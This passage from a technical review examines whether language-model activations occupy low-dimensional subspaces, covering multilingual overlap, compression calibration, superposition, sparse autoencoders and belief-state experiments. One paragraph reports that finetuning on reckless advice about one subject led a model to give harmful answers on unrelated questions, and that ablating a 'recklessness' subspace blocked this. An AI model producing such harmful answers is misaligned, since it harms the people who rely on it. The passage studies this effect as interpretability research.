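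In a larger comparison, tailcalled took 1,291 texts that Llama generated without a prompt, stacked the bases of their subspaces, and computed another SVD. The squared singular value of each resulting direction is the sum, over all texts, of the share of the direction's squared length that lies inside the text's subspace. These values ranged from about 625 to almost 1,291, which is the value for a direction inside every subspace. tailcalled concluded that about half the texts or more use each direction, and that Llama has no dimensions reserved for particular domains.

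tailcalled offers three possible explanations. The model may squeeze more features into its activations than they have dimensions (superposition), and so use every direction it can. Directions may have different meanings in different layers, in which case pooling the layers makes little sense. Or the model may have learned general methods of reasoning that it applies to all texts.

The post presents these findings as a null result from a few days' work and limits its claims to this method on this model. tailcalled also questions several choices: ranking directions by singular value rather than by their effect on predictions, using the probability of the text instead of the KL divergence, and treating each direction as either used or unused.

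### Text length and hidden overlap

The number of directions depends on the length of the text. A text of 71 tokens gives 32 × 71 = 2,272 vectors, the number that tailcalled counted for a similar continuation of the prompt about life. These vectors span at most 2,272 dimensions. The search cannot return more directions than there are vectors, because once n reaches the rank of the matrix, the projection leaves every vector and the model's predictions for that text unchanged. For a text of 20 tokens, the limit would be 640, however many dimensions the model uses in general. The 1,886 directions for the text about life are 83% of its limit, so a longer text might well have needed more.

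This argument assumes that the matrix contains everything that the projection affects. At one stage, tailcalled noticed that the code had stacked the attention outputs but left out the MLP outputs. That would explain why the text about relativity needed 3,329 directions even though its roughly 75 tokens give only about 2,400 attention outputs. More than 900 of those directions would then have no data along them, and SVD software chooses such directions arbitrarily. If the published overlaps still include this error, the arbitrary directions would have moved them closer to the values expected by chance.

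Even without any error, the comparison could miss a good deal of sharing because it gives all directions equal weight. Suppose that two subspaces of k dimensions have c directions in common and are otherwise random. The sum of their squared cosines is then about

c + (k − c)² / (d − c).

Two texts could share the directions that hold most of their variance and still look unrelated in this comparison. With k = 2,600 and d = 4,096, the sum is 1,650 if the subspaces have no common core. A common core of 50 directions raises it to 1,657, an increase of 0.4%. A core of about 120 directions raises it by 1%, and tailcalled treated deviations of that size as negligible. In the earlier example of a power-law spectrum with an exponent of 1.2, the first 50 components hold about 71% of the variance and the first 120 hold about 79%.

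The larger sample suggests that the subspaces share a common core. If the 1,291 subspaces were random and spanned 64% of the dimensions on average, the scores would fall between about 790 and 860, according to random matrix theory. The observed range is nearly ten times as wide. The highest-scoring directions lie almost entirely inside nearly every text's subspace, which would not happen with random subspaces.

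A score of 625, at the bottom of the range, could mean either that a direction lies in about half the texts' subspaces and is orthogonal to the rest, or that it lies at about 45° to all of them. Most of the generated texts were mathematics exercises, so their common subject may account for some of the sharing, and the sample cannot rule out domain-specific directions.

Pooling layers adds to the problem because the principal components change from layer to layer, which is why SliceGPT needed a different rotation for each attention and MLP component. Together, 32 layers with different directions fill much of the space even if each layer uses only a small part of it. This supports tailcalled's explanation about layers, though repeating the experiment one layer at a time would be a better test. That experiment would also need a reference pair, such as two halves of one long article, to show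 that the method can detect sharing.

### Eighty-eight languages in XLM-R

Chang and colleagues had far more data for each subspace and analysed each layer separately. They used web text in 88 languages, with 512 passages of 512 tokens for nearly every language, which gave about 262,000 vectors per language, or 341 per dimension. Their model, XLM-R, learned by filling in missing words, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT and Llama see only earlier tokens.

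For each language and layer, Chang and colleagues kept enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. The median subspace had 335 of 768 dimensions, and the results followed the same pattern for thresholds from 75% to 99%. Projecting a language's activations onto its own subspace generally raised perplexity only slightly.

Chang and colleagues projected one language's activations onto another language's subspace. This raised perplexity much more when the subspace passed through the other language's mean than when they shifted it to the mean of the language being tested. After the shift, perplexity for the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the tested language's own subspace. The shift tended to help more in deeper layers, so languages there differ mainly in their mean activations and less in the directions along which their activations vary.

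The comparison lacks a random subspace as a baseline. A random subspace of 335 dimensions would capture 44% of each language's variance on average, and the perplexity with it would show how much of the foreign subspace's success comes from real similarity between languages.

Chang and colleagues also compared the full covariance matrices, using the distance based on ratios of variances described in the last section. To make the distances easier to interpret, they rotated each language's principal axes by a known angle in randomly chosen planes and measured the distance between the rotated and original covariance matrices. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance between two languages matched a rotation of less than five degrees.

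The distance that matched a five-degree rotation also matched multiplying or dividing the spread along every axis by a factor of up to 1.6, which changes each variance by a factor of up to 2.6, so the small angle does not imply near-identity. For Spanish and Chinese in layer 8, the distance matched a rotation of two degrees or a factor of 1.53 in spread. Small rotations produce large distances because they move variance from high-variance directions into low-variance ones. In a plane where one axis has 100 times the variance of the other, a five-degree rotation changes the variance along some direction by a factor of 2.3. The five degrees are therefore not the angle between two languages' principal subspaces, and the projection test is better evidence that the languages share directions.

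Each language's mean activation carries information about its vocabulary. Chang and colleagues shifted one language's activations by the difference between its mean and a target language's mean, then projected them onto the target language's subspace. The share of predicted tokens that belonged to the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the original language's share fell from 75% to 21%. Other information, such as a token's position in the passage, lies along the same axes in every language, so it can be read from the activation without knowing the language. Nouns, verbs and adjectives also form similar clusters across languages.

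These results may overstate how similar languages are in general, because 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European. The subjects of the web texts also differ between languages, which could make some languages look less similar than they are.

### Languages in newer models

The four recent studies described here compare languages in models that predict the next token, but none repeats the projection test, so they provide only indirect evidence about shared subspaces.

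Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, gave Llama-3-8B the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean, and recorded the activation at the last token. In plots of the first two principal components, the languages form separate groups in the early layers, move closer together in the middle layers and separate again in the last layers. Japanese and Korean never fully join the others, while Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout.

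Tezuka and Inoue also checked whether a question has the same nearest neighbours in two languages. The agreement between English and each other language peaks in the middle layers. This shows that the model arranges the questions similarly in these languages, but not that it uses the same directions for them, because rotating all the Japanese activations into a perpendicular subspace would leave every neighbour unchanged.

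They also report that each language, especially Japanese and Korean, needs fewer dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the first and last layers than in the middle layers. With 1,000 vectors per language, no count could exceed 1,000. If many questions in a language end with the same particle or punctuation mark, the low counts in early layers may also reflect the choice of token, as in Xu and colleagues' results.

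Massive activations can also make languages look more alike than they are. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared measures of sharing between languages in 21 models, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages. One measure keeps the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, fits a cluster to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. Another, interlingual local overlap (ILO), uses the full activations and measures how thoroughly the languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbours. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on five tasks in other languages after training on English examples.

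| Model | Components for 98% of variance | Tokens that fit another language better | ILO (0 to 1) | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 90% | 0.63 | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 | 89% | 0.70 | 65% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 79% | 0.40 | 60% |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 3% | 0.44 | 55% |
| OPT-6.7B (mostly English) | 3,477 | 3% | 0.15 | 41% |

The component counts come from the layer where the cluster measure is highest. In the top three models, two components hold 98% of the variance at that layer, and a linear classifier using only those two identifies the language no better than chance. Using the remaining components, it is right 96 to 99% of the time. The cluster measure therefore indicates sharing because it excludes nearly everything that distinguishes the languages. Holmström and colleagues describe the problem as anisotropy, the tendency of activations to lie in a narrow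 cone. Massive activations are a likely cause of the two dominant components, since a single component held 99.9% of the variance in the related Qwen-2.5-7B.

XGLM has no such components, and it scores about the same on the cluster measure as OPT, a model trained mostly on English. But its languages mix about as much as BLOOM's on the neighbour measure, and it performs much better than OPT in languages other than English. Across all 21 models, accuracy in those languages had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the neighbour measure and 0.52 with the cluster measure.

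The classifier's success outside the dominant components doesn't contradict the results for XLM-R. A linear classifier can separate two languages whose activations have different means, even if those activations vary along exactly the same directions.

Work on Qwen models also suggests that the differences between languages are concentrated in a few directions. *When Less Language is More* (2025) removes a language subspace, with fewer dimensions than there are languages, from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In plots of the last-token activations, the other languages then move towards English, most clearly in the middle layers, while the upper layers keep more of the differences. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) applies the idea of shifting means to Qwen2.5-7B, to reuse a classifier trained in one language on another. The classifier detects whether the model knows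 the answer to a question. The study finds that texts which are not translations of each other also give usable estimates of the means.

### A Wikipedia basis for reviews and news

The effect of subject matter is harder to study than the effect of language, because nothing like translation can change a text's subject and keep everything else the same. One approach is to fit components to general text and test them on more specialized text.

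Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, fitted principal components to BERT's activations on a million sentences from Wikipedia. BERT is an early transformer that, like XLM-R, learned by filling in missing words. They used these components to represent film reviews, news articles and entries from the database DBpedia, and trained a linear classifier on the result. For comparison, they also used components fitted to each dataset and randomly chosen entries of the activation vector.

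Classifiers that used the Wikipedia components were less accurate than those that used the dataset's own components, but the gap was smaller than the gap to classifiers that used random entries. The leading components of general text are thus useful for other kinds of text. The DBpedia result is weaker evidence for this than the other two because DBpedia is drawn from Wikipedia.

The experiment covers only a small part of what BERT computes. Matton and de Oliveira used a single vector for each text, taken from a special token at the start, and their classifiers distinguished only two, four or fourteen categories. A subspace can preserve the difference between a good and a bad review and still lose most of the other variation.

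Training BERT on the classification task made the choice of components matter even less. With five components computed from Wikipedia text, the retrained model came within 0.4 percentage points of full accuracy on film reviews and news, and within about one point on DBpedia. Because such training pushes the categories apart and gives the directions between them much more variance, this result is little evidence that the original model used the same few directions for every subject.

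### Compression fitted to another corpus

Model compression is a more demanding test, because the compressed model has to predict every token. Many compression methods run a sample of text, called the calibration set, through the model to choose what to keep. If all text used the same directions in the same proportions, the choice of sample would hardly matter.

*Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (Zhu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the widely used method SVD-LLM depends on its calibration text. Let W be a weight matrix and X the matrix whose columns are its inputs for that text. The method finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, computes the SVD of WS and discards the components with the smallest singular values. Each singular value measures how much error discarding its component causes in the layer's output, but only for inputs that vary as those from the calibration text do.

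*FLRC* (2025) reports the effect of calibrating on one kind of text and testing on another. It compares SVD-LLM with a newer method for compressing Llama-3.2-3B, calibrating each on either WikiText-2 or C4, a large collection of web pages. The table gives the increase in loss over the uncompressed model, calculated from the perplexities.

| Method and compression | WikiText-2 test, WikiText-2 sample | WikiText-2 test, C4 sample | C4 test, C4 sample | C4 test, WikiText-2 sample |
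|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM, 10% | 0.63 | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| *FLRC*, 10% | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| SVD-LLM, 20% | 1.24 | 2.71 | 1.56 | 2.37 |
| *FLRC*, 20% | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.88 | 1.65 |

Calibrating on the other corpus makes the increase in loss 1.5 to 2.5 times as large, although both corpora are mostly English prose. Sampling noise probably explains little of this. In *SVD-LLM V2* (2025), changing the random seed or the size of a WikiText-2 sample changed the perplexity of LLaMA-7B by no more than 1% at 20% compression. In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026), changing the seed changed perplexity by up to 1.05 points. Calibrating on C4 instead of WikiText-2 raised the perplexity of SVD-LLM on WikiText-2 by 23 points at 10% compression, though on another model.

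Components computed from broader samples of text seem to be more widely useful. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* replaced WikiText-2 with FineWeb, a varied collection of web text. At a compression ratio of 0.7, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3-8B from 43.7% to 45.2% with the simpler version of the paper's method and from 49.9% to 51.2% with the full version.

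Zhu and colleagues measured how sensitive LLaMA-7B's loss on several datasets is to each component of an attention output matrix in layer 19. The strongest components were important for all the datasets, while the importance of the weaker ones depended heavily on the text. The loss depended mainly on the strongest components for WikiText-2 and on a more scattered selection for MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Calibration on specialised text such as MathQA also did the most harm to performance on other datasets.

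A common core with a variable tail could reconcile the evidence so far. Most directions in a large subspace belong to the tail, so a comparison that treats all directions equally can come out near chance. Weighting directions by variance gives the core more influence. The tail still matters for predictions, which would explain why compression fitted to the wrong corpus does so much damage.

If the tail varies with the text, choosing it separately for each prompt should help. Zhu and colleagues trained a small selector to do this while keeping the overall compression the same. At 20% compression, it raised SVD-LLM's average accuracy on seven tests from 44% to 48% and lowered perplexity on C4 from 15.8 to 14.2. Prompts with similar meanings tended to receive similar components, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Differences between prompts may not explain the whole gain, because the selector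 was also trained on 5,000 additional prompts and the budget was divided differently between layers.

The components in these experiments depend on the weights as well as the activations, and the methods compress many matrices at once, so errors build up from layer to layer. The experiments therefore show that differences between corpora matter for compression, but they do not measure how far apart the principal subspaces of the corpora's activations are.

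### Contrasts that carry over between subjects

The evidence for sharing between subjects is much stronger for selected contrasts. Nadaf's comparison of reckless and cautious speakers kept the words of each response the same, which removes most of the variation in the activations before the comparison. The overlap of 0.513 given earlier is an average over six pairs of subjects, whose overlaps range from 0.479 to 0.545, all far above chance.

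Nadaf also combined the four subjects into a common core, which captured 89% of the subspace for code and 94% of the subspace for sport. The baseline for these figures is different because the core has eight dimensions and is fitted to all four subjects. It would capture half of the average subspace even if the four subspaces were perpendicular to one another.

A training experiment suggests that the shared directions affect the model's behaviour. Training on bad advice about one subject can make a model give harmful answers about others. After such training, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful. When Nadaf removed the recklessness subspace from the activations throughout training, none of these answers were harmful, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But removing the recklessness subspace also stopped the model from learning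 the bad advice itself, so it may have prevented the harmful answers by blocking that learning, not just its spread to other subjects.

Feucht and colleagues compared subspaces across calculations with cyclic concepts, such as months. They trained a method to find 16 directions for each quantity in the calculation, such as the starting point or the number of steps. A set of directions is good if swapping the activation's coordinates along them between two prompts changes the answer as if the quantity itself had changed. The subspaces for the same quantity in different tasks overlapped much more than 1,000 random pairs did. The overlap for the answer rose around layers 16 to 20, where the model does the important part of the calculation.

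Different kinds of relation seem to use different directions. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of family trees, metro maps, social interactions, spatial layouts and the order of variables such as x and y. For each domain they trained a linear map under which the distance between two items indicates whether they are related, and the direction between them indicates how. The maps used largely separate subspaces, but those for spatial layouts and the order of variables overlapped markedly. Both of these domains involve positions along an axis.

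This doesn't conflict with the high overlaps for recklessness and style, because Nadaf kept the contrast the same and changed only the subject, while Diego-Simón and colleagues also changed the relation. Training may also exaggerate the separation, because several subspaces might represent the same relations equally well, and each trained map needs to find only one. Comparing two maps trained on different family trees would test this. If their subspaces also overlapped only slightly, the separation between family trees and metro maps would be weak evidence that Llama represents the two in separate subspaces.

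## Full-rank activations built from sparse features

A model can need nearly all the dimensions of its residual stream even if each token uses only a few directions, as long as different tokens use different ones. The usual explanation is superposition, which tailcalled also suggested for Llama-3-8B. In superposition, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and using only a few at once. A feature here is a property of the text that the model represents, such as being in French or inside a quotation.

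### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues proposed this hypothesis in 2022 after studying very small networks. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, restate it formally. Each activation is a sum

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_N v_N,

where the number of features N is much larger than the width d. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, the strength fᵢ is zero for most tokens, and the cosine between any two directions is close to zero.

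In d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Among 16,384 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, and even the closest of the 134 million pairs has a cosine of only about 0.18. If 20 features are active on a token, each with a strength of 1, the dot product of the activation with a feature's direction is about 1 if that feature is active and about 0 if it isn't. The typical error is √(20/1,024) ≈ 0.14, because the features' directions overlap slightly. With 1,000 active features, the error would be about 1, which is too large to tell active features from inactive ones, so superposition works only if features are sparse.

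Engels and colleagues extend the hypothesis to features that each occupy a few dimensions. In GPT-2, for example, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle. They also edited activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and showed that these models use such circles to calculate with days and months.

### Why principal components find little to cut

Assume that the strengths fᵢ are independent and all have the same variance s². The cross terms in the covariance matrix then vanish, which leaves

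C = s²(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + v_N v_Nᵀ).

For a random direction v of length 1, the average of vvᵀ is I/d, where I is the identity matrix. The expected covariance is therefore

C = (Ns²/d) I.

Under this covariance, as with pure noise, activations vary equally in every direction, so k components explain only k/d of the variance.

With finitely many features, some directions carry more variance than others by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread, as it did for sampling noise, but the number of features replaces the number of tokens, so collecting more text doesn't remove the spread. For 16,384 features in 1,024 dimensions, the variances range from 0.56 to 1.56 times the average. The top 20 principal components explain about 3% of the variance, compared with 2% (20/1,024) for a perfectly flat spectrum, and explaining 90% takes about 870 components. If 20 features are active per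 token, anyone who knew the 16,384 feature directions could write each activation exactly with 20 coefficients.

Real spectra are much steeper than this, but they are still compatible with superposition, because some features are more common or stronger than others and some tend to occur together. If the variance of the i-th feature were proportional to 1/i, the strongest 20 of the 16,384 features would hold 35% of the variance, and 20 principal components would explain at least that much. The spectrum cannot show whether superposition occurs, because Gaussian noise with the same covariance has the same spectrum but no features.

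### Sparse autoencoders against principal components

Sparse autoencoders provide a more direct test, because they should reconstruct activations well if sparse features exist. Delisle and Tan compared them with principal components at 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA uses the 64 components after the dominant first one for every token. Adaptive PCA chooses the 64 components with the largest coordinates for each token. The autoencoders choose 64 directions from a dictionary four times as large as the activation width. The table gives the share of the variance outside the first component that each method leaves unexplained.

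| Model | Width | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 74% | 64% | 28% |

The autoencoder leaves a smaller share unexplained than the PCA methods in every model, even though it must use some of its coefficients for the first component, which does not count toward the PCA methods' coefficients. These figures come from activations the autoencoders were trained on, but overfitting explains little of the advantage. On held-out text, the unexplained share was still 14% in GPT-2 and rose only to 33% in Qwen.

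Part of the advantage over fixed PCA comes from choosing directions separately for each token. Adaptive PCA alone achieves 23% to 57% of the improvement. Choosing directions per token helps even when there are no features to find. In Gaussian noise with equal variance in 768 directions, the 64 largest coordinates of each vector hold 39% of the variance on average, whereas a fixed set of 64 holds 8%. A low error therefore does not by itself establish that activations consist of sparse features. A useful control would be to train the same autoencoder on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the model's activations.

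K-means clustering is another useful baseline. It replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of centres, like a dictionary with one active entry per token. In two layers of Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 centres explains 72 to 87% of the variance. Basic sparse autoencoders do about as well, and better ones often exceed 90%. In an earlier calculation, clustering explained up to 90%, the same as autoencoders that use over 100 entries per token, but that calculation used a different definition of variance explained.

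Massive activations make even the corrected figures hard to interpret. In Delisle and Tan's sample, the first component held 82% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-70M. A clustering that did little more than separate the outlier tokens from the rest could therefore explain about 80% of the variance. If the first component held the same share in the text used for the clustering test, clustering could explain 87% of the total variance but as little as 28% of the variance outside that component.

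The model's predictions provide stronger evidence for sparse dictionaries. When Delisle and Tan put the 64-coefficient reconstructions back into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose by only 0.09, although a quarter of the variance outside the first component was missing. In the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, recovering 99% of the loss at a neighbouring layer took about 3,970 of the 4,096 principal components. If zeroing the stream left the model predicting uniformly over its 128,256 tokens, the loss would rise by about 9, so 99% recovery would also leave an increase of about 0.09. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different text, but the gap between 64 and 3,970 suggests that the dictionary captures much of the information the model uses for each token.

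### The cost of the dictionary

Counting only coefficients understates the storage a sparse autoencoder needs, because a sparse code must also record which dictionary entries are active. The GPT-2 dictionary has 3,072 entries, and specifying 64 of them takes about 445 bits, roughly the storage of 28 more 16-bit coefficients. It is therefore fairer to compare the autoencoder with fixed PCA using 92 components. Since the components are ordered by decreasing variance, the extra 28 can capture at most 28/64 of what the first 64 captured. All 92 together would leave at least 34% of the variance unexplained, while the autoencoder leaves 14%, which is still much better.

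The dictionary also takes up space. The one for GPT-2 contains 2.4 million numbers, compared with 49,000 for 64 principal components. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 67 million and 262,000. Computing the coefficients of new activations requires a second matrix as large as the dictionary.

For a large body of text, the size of the dictionary hardly matters for storage. The dictionary in the example has 16,384 features and contains 16.8 million numbers. With it, each token needs 20 coefficients and 219 bits to identify the active features, instead of 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the space saved exceeds the size of the dictionary after about 17,000 tokens. But the dictionary's size matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand the model, because they would have to study all 16,384 directions, even though each activation uses only 20 of them.

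### Error that sparse dictionaries do not remove

In the constructed example, the error of the right dictionary falls to zero at 20 coefficients. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share of the variance outside the first component fell from 18% with 32 coefficients to 15% with 64 and 11% with 128. Doubling the size of the dictionary at 64 coefficients reduced it to 13%. Like a power-law spectrum, GPT-2's error has no cutoff that would show how many features are active.

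Dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starts also differ. Across nine models, only 47 to 66% of the directions in one dictionary had a close match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in another. Random directions would almost never match this closely, so the matches reflect real structure in the activations, but the activations do not determine the full list of features.

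Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what the remaining error consists of. They used released autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which autoencoders reconstruct more easily. They tried to predict the error vector x − x̂ from the activation x with a linear map. This should work for features missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary omits a direction v entirely, the error contains fv, and a linear map can approximately read the coefficient f from the activation.

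The linear map explained 15 to 72% of the variance of the error vectors, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. Larger dictionaries reduced this linear part, as expected if they were adding missing features. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear part stayed a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active entries was fixed. It shrank somewhat at other layers.

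The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain less sparse structure than the linear part. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. A more powerful method of choosing the coefficients reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Restoring either part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the model uses both.

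This does not prove that some of the activation is inherently dense. If 200 features are active on a token and the code allows only 60 active entries, even a perfect dictionary must omit 140 features. The omitted features vary from token to token, so no linear map can fully predict the error. Consistent with this, the nonlinear part of the error shrank when the autoencoders used more active entries. The floor may therefore reflect the limit on active entries as much as a limit of the sparse description.

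### Small transformers with a known number of dimensions

The opposite case is a network whose activations occupy only a few dimensions. Researchers can produce one by training a small transformer on sequences generated by a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol optimally, an observer who sees only the symbols must track the probability of each hidden state. Together, these probabilities are called the belief state. They add up to 1, so with three hidden states the belief state varies in two dimensions and can be drawn as a point in a triangle.

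In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers of width 64 on such processes. They ran every possible sequence of up to ten symbols through the networks and computed the principal components of the activations. The table gives the variance explained at the final position in the network. The parameter x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, and α is the chance that a state emits its preferred symbol.

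| Process | 1 component | 2 components | 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.15, α = 0.2 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| x = 0.15, α = 0.6 | 49% | 77% | 98% |
| x = 0.5, α = 0.2 | 65% | 86% | 97% |
| x = 0.5, α = 0.6 | 46% | 71% | 89% |

Plots of the activations showed the fractal pattern that the theory predicts for the belief states. The theory also predicted a different fractal for the activations after attention but before the MLP, because attention can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens, whereas the exact update multiplies probabilities. The theory predicts that a token n places back contributes in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. When x is greater than 1/3, these contributions alternate in sign. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because its weights are never negative, and in the experiments a second head was necessary.

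The match is less exact in the component counts than in the plots. The process is symmetric in its three states, so the belief states vary equally in both dimensions of the triangle. If the activations only copied the belief states, the first two components would have equal variance, but at the final position the first has much more variance than the second. The first component may carry something else, such as a token's position, and in the top row of the table it is far larger than the components that follow. The experiment therefore validates PCA as a way to find a small subspace that contains the belief state, but not the assumption that the strongest components are the belief state.

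In the same line of work, Shai and colleagues trained networks on five processes at once. Capturing 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 components before training and 11 afterwards, close to the 10 needed to track the five processes separately. The networks also came to represent the processes in nearly perpendicular planes. They tended to track the processes separately even when this made predictions worse. When random symbols replaced some of the tokens, beliefs about the five processes became interdependent, so tracking them separately lost information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training, and expanded them later if there was enough noise.

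Shai and colleagues argue that larger models should be under even more pressure to separate the world into parts, since tracking all the parts jointly would take exponentially more dimensions. That may be right, but the activations of large models could still be high-dimensional. The total number of dimensions in their experiment was small because there were only five processes. A residual stream of width 4,096 has room for 2,048 perpendicular planes. If language involves more than 2,048 such processes, the planes can't all be perpendicular, and the model is again using superposition.

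In these experiments, the known process also generates all of the text, so no other structure in the text contributes to the variance. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested a more realistic case. A teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. Jerpelea ordered the directions in a ring and switched to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. A new transformer of width 768 then learned from 102 million tokens of this text.

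The new model tracked the hidden variable only partly. A linear map from its activations predicted the ideal belief state with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer. Jerpelea's average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the first two principal components. But this ring could have come from the context, because the preceding tokens always belong to the same state or, after a change, to a neighbouring one. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change in each text, the ring disappeared from the leading components.

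A direct search still found a plane in which the averages formed a ring, and the true order fitted better than the other 2,519 possible orders. This plane held 38% of the variance between the averages. The mean share over all possible orders is 2/7, or 29%, so the ring is real but weak. Jerpelea suggests that ordinary language takes up most of the residual stream. If so, a large model could contain many low-dimensional structures like those in the small transformers without any of them appearing in the leading components.

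Finding a belief state in a pre-trained model can also take many more principal components than the belief state has dimensions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B long sequences from artificial processes, without further training. For a process with three hidden states, the belief state has only two dimensions. The first nine principal components predicted it well in the early and late layers, but predicting it almost perfectly in nearly every layer took 243.

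Dai and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. For processes with four hidden states, they replaced an activation's first eight principal coordinates with those from a different sequence. In most layers, this shifted the model's predictions towards those appropriate to the other sequence. In the first few layers, a linear map could already read the belief state, but even replacing the whole activation had little effect when prediction required tracking the hidden state over many tokens. A linear map could also read the belief state in OLMo-2-1B, but replacing the activation did not produce this shift.

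## Low rank in the model's predictions

Some researchers call language models low-rank because of patterns in their predictions, not in their activations. A model can have low-rank predictions and full-rank activations, or the reverse. Claims about predictions and activations are easy to confuse because both rely on the SVD and involve power laws.

### The softmax bottleneck

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines the logit of token v as the dot product wᵥᵀh, where wᵥ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix W and h is the final activation. If the final activations for n contexts are the rows of a matrix H, the logits are HWᵀ, whose rank is at most the model's width d. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its logit vectors lie in a subspace with about 3% as many dimensions as they have entries. Log-probabilities differ from logits by one constant per row, which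 can raise the rank by at most one.

This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns logits into probabilities. It follows from the architecture, so it holds even before training. The limit is low only relative to the vocabulary size. If the columns of W are linearly independent, the logits have the same rank as the final activations, so the bottleneck is not evidence that fewer than d dimensions are enough.

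The bottleneck limits which complete distributions the model can produce, but even two dimensions can be enough for any token to be the top prediction. If the token vectors lie at different points on a circle, pointing h at one token's vector gives that token the highest logit, and making h longer pushes its probability towards 1. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) also makes this point, and treats the bottleneck mainly as a problem for training. The error signal has one number per token, but only a d-dimensional part of it passes back through W to the rest of the network.

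Yang and colleagues, who described the bottleneck in 2017, suspected that natural text needs a higher rank than models allow. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested this on about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models. Izzo counted which tokens followed each string in the corpus, then fitted a logit matrix of rank 2,560, the width of Pythia-2.8B, directly to the resulting distributions, without requiring a transformer to produce it. The matrix matched the distributions far better than any Pythia model did, so something other than the bottleneck must explain most of the models' error on these strings.

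Izzo acknowledges that a larger sample might need a higher rank, because the models make about 300 billion predictions during training. Strings with only one continuation in the corpus also make the test easier, since two dimensions are enough for them.

### A matrix of beginnings and continuations

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty study a stronger property, which the architecture does not guarantee. Their extended logit matrix has a row for each text beginning, or history h, and a block of columns for each continuation, or future f. The block holds the scores of possible next tokens z after the model has read h followed by f:

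L(h; f, z) = log p(z | h, f) − average over all tokens z′ of log p(z′ | h, f).

If this matrix has rank r, r numbers per history determine the model's predictions after every future in the matrix, and each score is a linear function of those numbers.

The softmax bottleneck does not imply a low rank here. Suppose each history contains a secret number from 1 to 100, and each future is a question about whether the secret is one particular number. The logit of "yes" is 1 if the numbers match and −1 if they don't, and the logit of "no" is the opposite. The final activation needs only one dimension to give these answers, but the matrix for 100 histories and 100 futures has rank 100, because no row is a linear combination of the others.

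For their main tests, Golowich, Liu and Shetty used about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from 200-character Wikipedia passages. Each passage supplied either a history or a future, so almost every combination joins two unrelated fragments. Storing the scores of all tokens would have taken about ten trillion numbers, so they kept only the scores of the 50 tokens most likely to follow each future on its own. Keeping 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results.

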